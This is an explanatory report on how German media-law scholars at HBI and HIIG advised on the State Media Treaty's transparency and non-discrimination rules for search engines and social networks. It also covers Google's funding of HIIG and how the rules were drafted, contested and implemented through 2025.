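# HIIG, the Hans-Bredow-Institut and Germany's State Media Treaty rules for search engines and social networks

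## The two institutes and their work on intermediaries before the treaty, to 2017

The State Media Treaty (Medienstaatsvertrag, MStV) is an agreement among Germany's 16 federal states that sets common rules for broadcasting and online media. It replaced the Broadcasting Treaty on 7 November 2020 and brought "media intermediaries" under German media law for the first time. These are services such as search engines and social networks, which gather, select and present other people's journalistic content without combining it into a package of their own. According to Medienanstalt NRW, the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, intermediaries have two main duties. They must explain the key criteria by which they collect, select and present content, and how they weigh them. They also may not discriminate against journalistic content, whether through undisclosed criteria or through the criteria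 themselves.

Wolfgang Schulz, a professor of media law in Hamburg, and several colleagues advised the states on these rules. Schulz is a director of two research institutes, the Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) in Hamburg and the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. The advice began with a report in 2014, four years before the states published a first draft of the treaty.

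### Why the states make media law

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, leaves to the states all legislation it does not assign to the federation, including legislation on broadcasting. The Federal Constitutional Court confirmed this in 1961, when it stopped the federal government from setting up a national television company. The 16 states sign joint treaties to keep their media laws uniform, as the lawyer Dümenil (2021) explains in *New Steps into Media Regulation*. The heads of government sign each treaty and the state parliaments then ratify it, according to *Ihre Ideen zum Medienstaatsvertrag*, a collection of public comments from the Rundfunkkommission, the states' joint broadcasting commission. Competition law is a federal matter, so a company like Google falls under both state and federal law.

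Article 5 of the Basic Law protects free expression, the press and broadcasting, and bans censorship. In the Federal Constitutional Court's reading, it does more than protect against interference. Schulz and Dankert (2016) explain in *Die Macht der Informationsintermediäre* that the court considers individual freedom of speech insufficient for free public opinion, because the media shape public debate as well as carry it, and whoever controls them can come to dominate it. The court concluded that the legislature must act to prevent this in broadcasting, so the states have a duty to secure diversity of opinion (Meinungsvielfalt). The Broadcasting Treaty did so partly by limiting the audience share that one company could reach in private national television and by requiring cable networks to carry the public channels.

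The same case law bars government from steering media content, because it could use the media against its critics. In 2014 the court limited politicians and other people close to the state to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national public broadcaster. Private broadcasting and online media are supervised by 14 state media authorities, which are independent of government and funded mainly by a small share of the household broadcasting fee. The authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein (MA HSH) is responsible for Google and Meta.

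The authorities also fill in the details of the treaties through their own statutes, and Schulz and Dankert thought one of these went too far. The Broadcasting Treaty defined a "platform" as a service that bundles channels "on digital transmission capacities". The authorities dropped those words in their statute and so widened the definition to services without a physical network, although their power to make statutes did not cover the definition.

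### HBI and HIIG

HBI is the older institute. According to its *History of the Institute*, the broadcaster NWDR and the University of Hamburg founded it on 30 May 1950 to study radio and television. Schulz joined its directorate in July 2001 and now chairs it. In 2019 HBI entered the Leibniz Association, a group of publicly funded research institutes. Under that arrangement, the federal government was to provide half of HBI's public funding, Hamburg 38 percent and the other states the rest.

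A board of trustees supervises HBI's management and appoints its scientific directors for five years at a time. In September 2026, the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Organisation, Financing and History* listed among the trustees one member each from MA HSH and the public broadcasters NDR and ZDF. HBI thus has its own ties to interested parties, since MA HSH enforces the rules on intermediaries and the broadcasters produce the kind of content that those rules protect.

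Three Berlin institutions founded HIIG: Humboldt University, the University of the Arts and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center. HIIG's own pages differ on whether this was in 2011 or 2012. The company entered the commercial register on 28 March 2012, according to its transparency report, *Transparenzbericht für das Geschäftsjahr vom 01. Januar bis 31. Dezember 2024* (2025). The Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) is HIIG's "integrated cooperation partner" under contracts of 2012 and 2024. Schulz became a director of HIIG in February 2012, according to HBI's *Prof. Dr. Wolfgang Schulz*, and kept his post in Hamburg.

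HIIG's part in the work on the treaty was small. The publication list on HIIG's *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr* includes general writing on intermediaries, such as a 2015 comparison of national case studies written with Urs Gasser, but none of the submissions on the treaty, which came from HBI. Schulz and his HBI colleague Stephan Dreyer wrote the 2018 statement on the draft, summarised in the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Courageous Step, Further Discussions Necessary*. HBI made a second submission (Hans-Bredow-Institut, 2019) and answered the later consultation on the detailed rules. HBI staff also wrote the 2016 and 2017 studies.

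### Google's money and HIIG's safeguards

Schulz was one of HIIG's directors while he advised on rules that bind Google, whose money had made the institute possible. Google gave 4.5 million euros for 2011 to 2013 and promised another 4.5 million for 2014 to 2016, according to HIIG's press release *Institut für Internet und Gesellschaft sichert langfristige Finanzierung* (2013). The contract also included an optional 2.25 million euros in follow-up funding, and up to 2.25 million more to supplement money that HIIG raised elsewhere by 2019. In May 2019 a Google subsidiary, GFI, gave a final 4.5 million. Other sources covered about half of that year's budget, according to HIIG's *Internet research in Germany supported by 4.5 Million* (2019). Without the optional sums, the total is 13.5 million euros. Google remained the main funder until 2023, according to HIIG (2025), and three German foundations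 have since provided four million euros.

HIIG points to several safeguards. Its *Fundraising Governance* (2025) bars funders from influencing research or choosing staff and commits the institute to publishing all results. These rules are part of every funding agreement. The research directors, who hold posts at academic institutions, set the agenda, and an international advisory board evaluates it. Ombudspersons handle questions of good scientific practice. In 2024 the first of them was Uwe Hasebrink, who had run HBI with Schulz for two decades.

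Google also has a seat on the board that supervises HIIG's parent foundation. In 2024, Google's director of government affairs and public policy for the German-speaking countries held that seat, one of seven. Board members take no instructions from those who send them. Schulz serves unpaid on the foundation's two-member executive board, while HIIG's research directors receive an allowance of 2,000 euros a month.

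Rules like these can stop a donor from dictating results, but an institute still has an interest in keeping its largest donor content. The better test is therefore whether the advice itself suited Google.

### The 2014 report and the federal-state commission

Schulz's first contribution was *Konvergenz und regulatorische Folgen* (Convergence and Regulatory Consequences), a report he wrote with the law professor Winfried Kluth for the states' broadcasting commission. By convergence they meant that the boundaries between transmission routes were dissolving while business models and habits of use changed too. German law had separate rules for television, the press and telecommunications, and these categories are harder to apply when the same video can reach viewers by cable, by app or through a search result.

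At the end of 2014 the federal and state governments set up a joint commission on the problem, and it used the report to identify issues and develop options. Carsten Brosda, then the Hamburg official responsible for media, wrote in his foreword to Schulz and Dankert's study that the report had decisively structured the debate. Brosda was a politician who took part in that debate, but his praise fits the commission's use of the report.

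One of the commission's working groups took up intermediaries in early 2015. Brosda describes its task as finding ways to make these services more transparent and to check whether especially influential ones discriminate. Most intermediaries imply that they rank content only by its relevance to the user. The group wanted them to state this promise openly and to mark any departure from it. A separate group dealt with platforms, the services that bundle channels into a package. The later treaty keeps this division, and its two main duties for intermediaries address the first group's concerns, transparency and discrimination.

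### The 2016 study of intermediaries' power

Schulz and Kevin Dankert, also of HBI, built on the 2014 report in a study for the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a foundation close to the Social Democrats. They presented it as an overview with some initial ideas, and warned against too quickly inferring a duty to regulate from broadcasting case law. That case law rests on how audiences use television and how it affects them, whereas people use search engines in far more varied ways.

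Schulz and Dankert first distinguished intermediaries from similar services. Media companies choose content, and their audiences expect them to base that choice on what matters to society. Trading sites such as eBay also connect two sides, but they deal in goods and have little influence on public opinion. Platforms in the sense of broadcasting law, such as cable networks, were harder to distinguish. A household often depends on a single cable connection, which justifies obliging the operator to carry certain channels. Users can change search engines by entering a different address in the browser, though leaving a social network is much harder because their contacts stay behind. They concluded that the rules for platforms could not simply be extended to intermediaries, although individual elements might be.

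Their typology has five kinds of service: search engines, sites for user-generated content such as YouTube, microblogs such as Twitter, social networks such as Facebook, and app stores. They advised against basing legal duties on these types, because one service can meet several needs for information and several services can meet the same need. The more useful distinction is the kind of influence. A newspaper influences opinion directly through what it publishes, and a network operator can influence it through control of the infrastructure. An intermediary leaves content unchanged but affects how likely people are to see it, either by selection (whether an item appears at all) or by sorting (how prominently it appears). App stores select, because publishers must apply for admission. General search engines mostly sort, because they index every accessible page unless its owner objects.

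The study also separates dangers that public debate tends to conflate. A search engine that favours its own shopping service raises a question of competition. Personalisation that narrows what people see (the "filter bubble") and public-interest content that users cannot easily find both raise questions of diversity of opinion. The study is mainly concerned with the abuse of power over opinion by discriminating against content that matters to public debate. It treats such manipulation as possible at least in theory, and influence on an election as conceivable.

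Competition law covers part of this last danger. In 2015 the Federal Cartel Office indicated that a search engine abuses its position when no legitimate business motive can explain its conduct, for instance when a measure serves only to punish someone. That would help a publisher whose site vanished from the index without a plausible reason. Competition law helps much less with how results are sorted, because it requires market power and market dealings, it protects competition rather than public debate, and outsiders can hardly prove what an algorithm did.

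Schulz and Dankert rejected two obvious remedies. One was a duty of neutrality. Ranking means treating content unequally, and they saw no objective criterion that would separate abuse from the ordinary service. The other was official inspection of the algorithm, which they considered legally doubtful and of little use. Even the provider of a complex system cannot force a particular result except by overriding it, and partial disclosure of the code would hardly reveal a bias. They proposed to protect users' trust in what a service claims to be:

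- Services above a certain reach would declare their orientation. One with a political or religious leaning would state it, and one without would bind itself to program mainly in the user's interest. The law could prescribe parts of the declaration, such as limits on manual changes to results.
- Services would give notice when their orientation changes, and an officer inside the company would check that it keeps to the declaration.
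- App stores would give access to journalistic apps and publish their criteria for admission.
- Alongside this there would be monitoring, and lawmakers would examine whether researchers need legal exceptions to audit or reverse-engineer the systems.

The declaration is the weak point. A company can defend almost any ranking as the one its users want, so it is hard to show that it has broken a promise to serve their interest. Prescribing what the declaration must contain would help, but the proposal only sketched such requirements.

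Google could welcome the advice's rejection of neutrality and of algorithm inspection, and its suggestion that the industry might adopt the scheme through self-regulation. The company had less reason to like the proposals for binding declarations, limits on manual intervention and legal protection for researchers who reverse-engineer its systems.

### The 2017 study of users

All of this assumed that intermediaries affect how people form opinions, but there was little evidence on this. In 2015 the state media authorities commissioned HBI to study the question. Schmidt, Merten and colleagues (2017) report the results in *Zur Relevanz von Online-Intermediären für die Meinungsbildung*. Unlike Schulz and Dankert's, their list of intermediaries includes messaging services such as WhatsApp and leaves out app stores.

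The researchers worked with six groups of people who already knew one another, chosen to cover different ages and degrees of political engagement. The groups included a clique of school pupils, a fan club and a local initiative on transport policy. Each group held a discussion, and three of its members then gave individual interviews, 18 in all. The researchers asked how relevant intermediaries are when people inform themselves about public issues, what part these services play in how people form opinions, and what users know about how the services select content.

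Intermediaries turned out to be everywhere in the participants' lives but seldom at the centre of how they followed public affairs. The exceptions were people with a strong interest in news, who used the services strategically. Otherwise the role varied by service:

| Service | Role in the participants' accounts |
|---|---|
| Google | Habitual tool for targeted searches, though few knew how to use its full range |
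| Facebook | News mostly encountered in passing, unless a person's contacts took up an issue |
| YouTube | Not mainly a source on public issues, but a route to them by search, habit or recommendation |
| WhatsApp | Exchange with people they knew, with a potential for forming opinions in groups that was only beginning to show |

Participants rated intermediaries below traditional journalism and face-to-face conversation for forming their own views. Most had some basic knowledge of how the services work, and personalised advertising had often prompted them to think about it. Few used technical tools to protect themselves.

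Recommendations can still matter, as in the case of Luisa, a 17-year-old in the youth group of an environmental organisation. After she watched a documentary on climate change on YouTube, the site suggested a professionally made film that denied human influence on the climate, and she was left unsure what to believe.

An earlier HBI survey had a somewhat different result. According to Brosda's foreword, HBI asked in 2011 which media matter most for forming political opinions, and "Google" came second. Both results can be true, since people may depend on a search engine to find journalism and still credit the journalism with their opinion.

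The study did not aim to produce figures for the population, and six groups could not provide them. Its findings on influence also rest on what participants noticed and remembered, so participants could not report articles that a ranking had kept them from seeing. Measuring that effect would require an experiment that varies the ranking, or data from the companies. The researchers also did not compare how the services treat different publishers, so the study offers no evidence on whether intermediaries discriminate against journalistic content, a practice the treaty later banned.

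## The draft, the institute's objections and the rules adopted, 2018 to 2020

The states published a discussion draft of the treaty in July 2018, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The public could comment until 30 September, and the Rundfunkkommission der Länder said it had read every submission. HBI submitted its comments on 26 September. In *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder*, Schulz and Dreyer (2018) welcomed the plan to bring new services under media law. They called it courageous because studies had cast doubt on whether filter bubbles and echo chambers affect large parts of the population. They supported the transparency rules for intermediaries but had serious doubts about a general ban on discrimination.

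### What the draft proposed

The draft defined media intermediaries much as the treaty does now, and listed search engines, social networks, app portals, portals for user-generated content, blogging portals and news aggregators as examples. It exempted services with fewer than one million users a month in Germany. Other services would have to publish their criteria for selecting and presenting content, including the weight of each criterion.

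The ban on discrimination applied to intermediaries that potentially had an especially high influence on whether people notice journalistic content. It barred them from unfairly obstructing such content or treating it differently without an objective reason. A second paragraph described discrimination as a "deliberate and targeted" departure from the general selection rules that the company had to publish. The states marked the whole ban as open for discussion. Google (2018) pointed out in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf zu den Bereichen Rundfunkbegriff, Plattformregulierung und Intermediäre* that the states had not agreed on whether the ban was necessary or enforceable.

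Helberger, Leerssen and van Drunen (2019), legal scholars at the University of Amsterdam, examined the draft in a post republished by the media law blog Inforrm. They knew of no earlier European proposal, and possibly none elsewhere, that would have made diversity a legal duty for the algorithms that rank posts on social networks.

### The arguments about a ban on discrimination

Schulz and Dreyer's first objection was that the category "intermediary" covers very different services. A search engine has to handle a question about regional news differently from one about the parasites of hippopotamuses, and it uses many earlier queries to determine how broad the results should be. A social network has to sort messages from friends, relatives and acquaintances, some of whom share journalism with one another. They thought "intermediary" was a useful umbrella term in political debate, but that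 as a legal category it kept lawmakers from setting different duties for different services. They wanted the definitions to name the function each kind of service has in forming opinion.

Schulz and Dreyer also argued that users want unequal treatment, because people usually expect results that fit their own needs. They saw personalisation as an expression of users' freedom of information. Schulz had said in a 2018 interview that "a search engine that sorts information at random would be useless". This is a good argument against a duty of neutrality, but it is weaker against the draft's second paragraph. A search engine can personalise results without departing from its published rules, but it does depart from them if it singles out a newspaper for demotion.

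The third objection was that a rule in favour of journalism harms everyone else in the ranking. Schulz and Dreyer took the example of a search about Oman:

- Suppose the law requires a search engine to include a range of media sources on current events in the country.
- The first page of results has only so many places, and news reports now take more of them.
- Travel agencies that specialise in Oman may drop off the first page, although some of the people searching want to book a holiday.

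Media law would thus disadvantage businesses that have nothing to do with its purpose. It could also push down non-journalistic content that contributes to public opinion but falls outside the constitutional duty to secure diversity. The example assumes a stronger rule than the draft contained, since a ban on discrimination does not by itself oblige anyone to add news. But it does show that if a regulator orders one result moved up, others must move down.

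Helberger and colleagues worried, conversely, that a ban on discrimination does too little for diversity. When people have far more information than they can read, a service may have to give some content extra visibility to provide a diverse offering. The ban might even discourage companies from promoting trustworthy news, because doing so treats publishers unequally. Both the Council of Europe and the European Commission, through its code of practice on disinformation, were asking platforms to promote such news.

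The Amsterdam scholars nevertheless saw a use for the ban, because platforms were launching their own content services and could favour them over competitors. They expected a media law rule to be easier to enforce against this than competition law, which requires a test of market power. Schulz and Dreyer's statement does not discuss intermediaries favouring their own services, which is a gap in their case against the ban.

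Fourth, Schulz and Dreyer doubted that regulators could prove a company had departed from its stated criteria. Regulators would judge this by the company's own description, which had to be in plain language even though the algorithms are complex. Schulz and Dreyer also expected difficulties with publishing exact weights, which might be trade secrets.

Google gave the example of searches for "Bundestag", the German parliament. These normally lead to pages about what the parliament does, but just after an election many news articles contain the word, so the algorithm gives much more weight to how recent a page is. Google concluded that there is no single weighting to publish. It had also made 2,453 changes to its search in 2017, many of them to counter manipulation, and warned that announcing each one would help spammers.

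Nelson and Jaursch (2020) also raised the problem of proof in *Germany's new media treaty demands that platforms explain algorithms and stop discriminating*, which examined a later version of the treaty for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making. They praised the treaty's goals but found many provisions vague. Because the transparency rules were the basis for judging discrimination, they found it hard to imagine how anyone could prove or disprove it. They thought the treaty's success depended on whether the media authorities could define the rules clearly and find the resources to enforce them.

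Schulz and Dreyer's most fundamental objection was to the state judging rankings. A regulator can check objectively whether a channel has access to a cable network and what it pays, but to find discrimination in a ranking, the regulator has to know what a correct selection would look like. They argued that it is for society to decide how to conduct its debates, and that the constitution keeps the state out of that decision. They feared that the ban could open the way to regulation based on political views, if not immediately, then in some hypothetical future.

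Helberger and colleagues likewise warned that letting a regulator prescribe ranking criteria could quickly lead to censorship or propaganda. The German plan reduces this risk because the media authorities are independent of government and the draft's second paragraph measured a company against its own rules. The risk is greater where regulators are weaker. Iva Nenadic, a media policy expert quoted by Nelson and Jaursch, cautioned against giving media authorities more powers before their independence is secure. Research at her centre found that more than half of EU member states lacked safeguards against political appointments.

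If the states kept the ban anyway, Schulz and Dreyer wanted them to make clear, for instance in the treaty's official reasons, that a company may treat content unequally to obey the law. Otherwise a ban in one field could create duties in another. Their example was the special copyright of press publishers. If publishers can demand a fee for the display of their content, a search engine may leave that content out to avoid an infringement. If this counted as discrimination, the engine would in effect have to buy a licence. The Federal Cartel Office had already accepted such a justification in competition law.

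### The user threshold and social bots

Schulz and Dreyer understood why the draft exempted small services, but they saw no evidence for the threshold of one million users. They compared a service specialising in certain political views, with just under a million users, to a general search engine with just over a million. It is hard to see why the first should have less potential influence on opinion. They suggested that the states consider market share or market dominance instead. A dominance test would exempt more small general services, but it would not obviously cover the specialised political service either.

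The draft also required labels on social bots, accounts that post automatically while appearing to be human. Schulz and Dreyer objected that the duty treated all automated messages alike, although their importance for public opinion differs widely. A bot that posts statements a person wrote beforehand is also a means of expression, and freedom of expression includes the choice of means.

It was also unclear whether the duty fell on the social network as well as the person running the bot. Networks could detect bots only to a limited extent. If they had to search for them actively, the duty might conflict with the EU's E-Commerce Directive, which prohibits general monitoring obligations. Nelson and Jaursch added that researchers had shown that many supposed bots were human beings.

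### The rules adopted

The states revised the draft in July 2019, approved the treaty that December and signed it by 28 April 2020. The government of Schleswig-Holstein explained the treaty to its parliament, the Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, in the bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Staatsvertrag zur Modernisierung der Medienordnung in Deutschland* (2020).

A service counts as a media intermediary if it "also" handles other people's journalistic content, even if it mostly carries other things. Unlike a media platform, it does not combine this content into an "overall offering", a phrase that Schulz and Dreyer had found unclear. Under the Schleswig-Holstein bill, a service is not a media platform if its provider does not itself decide which content is available. Search engines, social networks and usually app stores therefore fall outside the platform rules, which do cover television streaming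 services such as Zattoo.

The rules apply to services intended for use in Germany, wherever the company is based (§ 1(8)). The draft had the same test, and its wording, reproduced in Vodafone's *Stellungnahme Medienstaatsvertrag*, calls for an overall assessment of factors such as the service's language. Google objected that the test conflicted with the EU's country-of-origin principle, and the dispute returned when regulators began to apply the treaty. Every intermediary covered must name a representative in Germany who can receive legal documents (§ 92), and the representative's location determines which media authority is responsible.

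§ 91 exempts intermediaries that average fewer than one million users a month in Germany over six months. It also exempts those that specialise in goods or services and those that serve only private or family purposes. A search function built into someone else's service can still count as an intermediary.

**Transparency.** Under § 93, a company must publish the criteria that decide whether content gets onto the service and stays there. It must also publish the central criteria for gathering, selecting and presenting content, their weighting, and information on how its algorithms work. Users must be able to notice and reach this information easily at any time, and the company must explain the criteria and algorithms in plain language. If a service specialises in particular themes, the company must make that visible. It must also immediately disclose changes to the criteria or the specialisation.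 These last duties resemble what Schulz and Dankert proposed in 2016, that services declare their orientation and announce when it changes.

§ 93 does not mention trade secrets, but according to the Schleswig-Holstein bill, companies do not have to reveal them and can largely choose how to fulfil the duty. This creates a tension, because the exact weights are the information a company is most likely to call a trade secret.

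**Discrimination.** § 94 protects only journalistic-editorial content, and only where the intermediary has an especially high influence on whether people notice it. Discrimination can take two forms:

- The company systematically departs from the criteria it has to publish, to the benefit or detriment of a particular offering and without an objective reason. An example would be a search engine that says it ranks news by relevance and date but keeps pushing one newspaper down regardless of both.
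- The criteria themselves systematically and unfairly obstruct offerings, directly or indirectly. The bill's example is an algorithm that always treats content from certain ethnic groups worse.

Without the second form, a company could escape the ban by publishing an unfair rule and following it. According to the bill, a company may also breach the ban in ways its published rules do not cover, because the published explanation is for users while the ban protects media companies. This partly answers the objection that a plain-language description is too imprecise a standard, though § 94 refers only to the criteria that a company must publish.

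Only the affected provider of journalistic content can complain to the media authority. In obvious cases the authority may also act on its own initiative, and it can check compliance with the transparency rules at any time. Helberger and colleagues had called the limit on complaints in the draft a missed opportunity, because researchers and campaign groups had done much to expose how platforms select content. Nelson and Jaursch worried about independent creators on YouTube, who already complained that the site's trending list favoured publishers and traditional media. The limit protects regulators from a flood of complaints, but it makes enforcement depend on publishers noticing that something is wrong.

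Intermediaries must give the responsible media authority the documents it needs on request (§ 95). This applies even to services that § 91 exempts from everything else, so that the authority can check whether a service is below the threshold. The authority passes each case to the Commission for Licensing and Supervision (ZAK), where all the media authorities have a seat, and must follow the ZAK's decision. It can then issue a formal objection, prohibit the conduct or block the service, but a prohibition must be proportionate. Fines under § 115 can reach 500,000 euros, which is a small sum for the largest companies.

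§ 96 leaves further details to a joint statute of the media authorities, on which HBI answered questions in August 2020.

### How the advice compares with the outcome

The ban on discrimination changed most between the draft and the treaty. The draft combined a broad clause on unequal treatment with the phrase "deliberate and targeted". The treaty replaces both with a complete definition that covers only systematic conduct. A publisher no longer has to prove the company's intent, which is hard to do from outside, but does have to show a pattern. A single deliberate demotion might therefore escape the rule.

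The academics Cornils and Liesem also commented on the draft, in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrages der Rundfunkkommission der Länder*. They said they were not writing on behalf of any interest group. The table compares their positions and Google's with the institute's.

| Point | Schulz and Dreyer's advice | Treaty | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discrimination | Reconsider it | Kept, but only for systematic conduct | Google opposed it; Cornils and Liesem doubted that authorities could enforce it |
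| Single category | Distinguish services by function | Kept | Google called the definitions unclear; Cornils and Liesem largely accepted them |
| One million users | Give evidence or consider market share | Kept, as a six-month average | Cornils and Liesem questioned the figure and suggested an average |
| Weighting of criteria | Impractical, and perhaps a trade secret | Kept; the bill says trade secrets are safe | Google asked for protection of trade secrets |
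| Obeying other laws | Accept it as a justification | Not mentioned in § 94, which allows any "objective reason" | Google raised a related conflict with the EU disinformation code |
| Social bots | Reconsider the label | Kept; the bill says networks need not search for bots | Cornils and Liesem saw no legal need for it |

The treaty moved towards the institute's position on some points, but this does not prove that the institute caused the changes. Google had asked that publishers be able to complain only about repeated and intentional violations. The treaty met the first half of that request with the word "systematic" but dropped the draft's reference to intent. On trade secrets, Google could cite the federal-state commission's 2016 report, which had already called for their protection. The Schleswig-Holstein bill describes the narrower ban as a compromise among the states, which had argued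 over whether they needed one. All 16 governments had to agree, so a limited rule was likely even without the institute's advice.

The submissions also show that the advice on discrimination largely suited Google. Both argued that search engines have to treat content unequally, that the ban would harm non-journalistic content and that nobody had a workable test. Google cited Schulz's 2014 report with Kluth to argue that regulation should protect users rather than publishers. But Cornils and Liesem had similar doubts, as did the Monopolies Commission, an independent body that advises the federal government on competition, whose 2018 report Google quoted. These views were common enough among experts that Google's funding of HIIG is not needed to explain them.

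The institute and Google disagreed on other points. Google considered transparency rules unnecessary in principle and wanted wide discretion over what to publish. Schulz and Dreyer supported a legal duty of transparency. They also criticised the draft for leaving intermediaries out of media concentration law, which still centred on television, and called for a debate on whether the media authorities had enough expertise and resources. Concentration law could have restricted Google far more than a duty to explain its rankings. The states left the reform of concentration law out of the treaty and promised a proposal for the next revision.

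## Detailed rules and the first discrimination complaints, 2020 to 2025

The state media authorities (die medienanstalten) started work on the statute (Satzung) before the treaty was in force. Dreyer and Schulz answered the authorities' questionnaire, *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären* (2020), for HBI on 20 August 2020. The authorities had asked respondents to leave out general remarks on media policy, but Dreyer and Schulz made some because the states had changed the treaty considerably since the last public consultation and had not held another on the final version.

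### One text for two readers

Dreyer and Schulz considered the transparency rules sound in principle, but they found that § 93 serves two purposes. Its wording is aimed at users, including publishers, who should understand how a service selects and sorts content so that they can question the results. § 94 uses the same selection and sorting criteria to define discrimination, so the published explanation also becomes a standard for regulators.

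A user needs a short explanation in plain language, while a regulator who suspects that a service has demoted a newspaper needs technical detail. Dreyer and Schulz pointed out that each simplification for users makes discrimination harder to assess. For example, most people would understand a search engine's explanation that it prefers "relevant and recent" pages, but almost any order of results would fit that description. Dreyer and Schulz wanted the statute to set different standards for informing users and for assessing discrimination.

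They also doubted that publishing information would help users much by itself. People have to notice the information, understand it, relate it to their own values and consider it important enough to change what they do. Long lists of criteria make each of these steps harder. Other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation and its rules on treating platforms' business users fairly, already required similar explanations. In the worst case, a company would have to publish several nearly identical texts under different names, and users would not know which was meant for them.

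### No single algorithm

Dreyer and Schulz objected that the duty to announce changes to the criteria assumes one algorithm that changes now and then. Large services make small changes several times a day and run many versions in parallel for different groups of users, partly to test which works best.

This affects complaints as well as explanations. If a publisher complains about its ranking, the regulator has to know which version of the system was in use at the time. By the time it investigates, the company may have changed the system considerably. Dreyer and Schulz thought it practically impossible to reconstruct the alleged discrimination under these conditions.

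It is also hard to say which criteria are "central". A search engine may evaluate several hundred signals, and their importance can depend on the query. Many signals overlap or serve the same end, so explaining them one by one would be repetitive. Dreyer and Schulz suggested that companies describe the aims of their selection and then name groups of signals that serve each aim. They thought users would learn more from a company's motives and aims than from individual criteria.

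Aims are easier to understand and change less often than signals. But they are vaguer, so this advice helps users more than it helps a regulator looking for a breach.

### How to detect discrimination

The authorities asked which methods could reveal a service's criteria and show discrimination. Dreyer and Schulz replied that comparative research on these systems was still in its early days, and described several approaches:

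- **Automated searches.** Researchers enter the same search terms many times, record the results and measure how much they differ. This works for search engines, but not for services that select content through a person's network of contacts.
- **Simulated users.** For social networks, researchers create profiles that behave like people of a certain age, with certain interests or political views. The profiles imitate real use only roughly.
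- **Interviews and media diaries.** Real users report what they see and do.

Repeating a study can show changes over time. With the automated methods, researchers reverse-engineer the system by inferring how it works from patterns in the recorded content. Dreyer and Schulz saw limits to collecting the data and drawing conclusions from it when systems are highly complex. A study may find that one newspaper appears less often than another, but the cause could be the newspaper's topics, its readers' behaviour or a rule that disadvantages it.

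They considered another test more realistic, in which a regulator samples a service's results and checks whether they contradict its published criteria. If a service states that it sorts news by date, a sample in which one publisher's new articles regularly appear below older ones would refute the claim. But they noted that the company writes the criteria. It can choose wording that no sample could contradict, and a personalised service can also justify departures from its criteria by citing its users' information needs.

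A regulator might instead compare results with a standard of fair distribution. The treaty's official reasons suggest this approach, since they describe discrimination as the systematic over- or under-representation of certain journalistic offerings, for example because of their political orientation. Dreyer and Schulz replied that no such standard exists for search results. The idea comes from the regulation of broadcasting platforms, where the number of places is limited. A search engine would also need a standard for the position of each result. If a service favoured journalistic quality, they argued, many publishers would rank lower and so be under-represented, although the service had not discriminated against any particular one.

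### The "especially high influence" condition

Dreyer and Schulz saw two ways to establish the especially high influence that § 94 requires. One was representative research on how people use all media. But most people also watch television, listen to the radio or read newspapers, so such research might show that intermediaries have no especially high influence on most of the population. HBI's 2017 study, in which participants rated intermediaries below traditional journalism, makes this result conceivable.

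The other way is to estimate potential influence from the number of users and of journalistic offerings on the service. This is easier to measure, but it shows only how much influence a service could have. Dreyer and Schulz predicted that the condition would be one of the points on which cases under § 94 fail in court.

### Industry's objections

The authorities had a full draft of the statute by January 2021. Bitkom, an association of more than 2,700 digital companies, commented on it in *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2021). It objected in general that the authorities may only fill in the details of the treaty, and that the draft went further. Schulz and Dankert had made a similar complaint in 2016 about an earlier statute on platforms. The table compares some of Bitkom's objections with the final text.

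| Draft of January 2021 | Bitkom's objection | Final statute |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user counts for each distinct function | The treaty looks at the service as a whole | Dropped |
| Companies describe the aims of their central criteria | These are largely confidential business strategies | Kept, as "optimisation goals" |
| Information at most two links away and without a login | Too narrow a reading of the treaty | Kept |
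| Regulators also apply criteria that a company should have published | Unclear and without limit | Kept |
| Publishers may submit the share of their views that comes through the service | Personalisation makes this poor evidence | Dropped |
| Regulators may question employees as witnesses | The treaty does not provide for this | Kept |
| Regulators may demand internal documents | Trade secrets need protection | Kept, with a procedure for secrets close to Bitkom's wording |

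Bitkom obtained better protection for documents but did not defeat the main duties. It also wanted the statute to accept enforcing a company's own terms and fighting disinformation as reasons for unequal treatment. The authorities added neither to the list, but the list is open, so a company can still argue for them.

### Why the statute took until 2025

The authorities notified the European Commission of a draft dated 15 March 2021, Landesmedienanstalten's *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2021). Lower Saxony's version, Niedersächsische Landesmedienanstalt's *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2021), is dated 1 December 2021. The December version never came into force. A notice in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern's official gazette, Amtsblatt M-V (2024), later confirmed this for Mecklenburg-Vorpommern.

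The 14 authorities issue the statute jointly, so each has to adopt a matching text. According to Etteldorf (2025), in *Statute on the regulation of media intermediaries comes into force*, a drafting error at first prevented them from adopting it unanimously. They tried again in 2024. The version in Landesanstalt für Medien Nordrhein-Westfalen's *Satzung zur Regulierung von Medienintermediären gemäß § 96 Medienstaatsvertrag* (2024), dated 6 September, would have lapsed if any authority had failed to publish a matching text by the end of the year. All of them published one in time, and the statute came into force on 1 January 2025.

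The error explains why the first attempt failed, but not why the second took almost three more years. The treaty applied throughout, so regulators had to enforce its transparency and discrimination rules without agreed details.

### What the statute requires

Companies must publish their information in German. They must describe the technical, economic and other conditions that determine whether content appears at all. If they filter content or move it up or down, they must name the kinds of content affected and give their reasons. They must also disclose whether payments influence access or visibility.

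The treaty requires companies to disclose their ranking criteria and how they weight them, and the statute adds the goals they optimise for. Companies must also explain the main steps of the ranking process, the data they use, how far they personalise results and what users can do to influence them. They must disclose any special treatment of their own content or that of affiliated companies and partners. The January 2021 draft lacked this disclosure duty, which addresses the self-preferencing that Helberger and colleagues had raised in 2019.

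A company must announce important changes to its criteria immediately and all other changes at least every four months. This is stricter than the treaty's official reasons, which generally required companies to announce only significant changes. It also goes against the advice of Dreyer and Schulz, who had warned that such detailed duties could overwhelm both companies and users.

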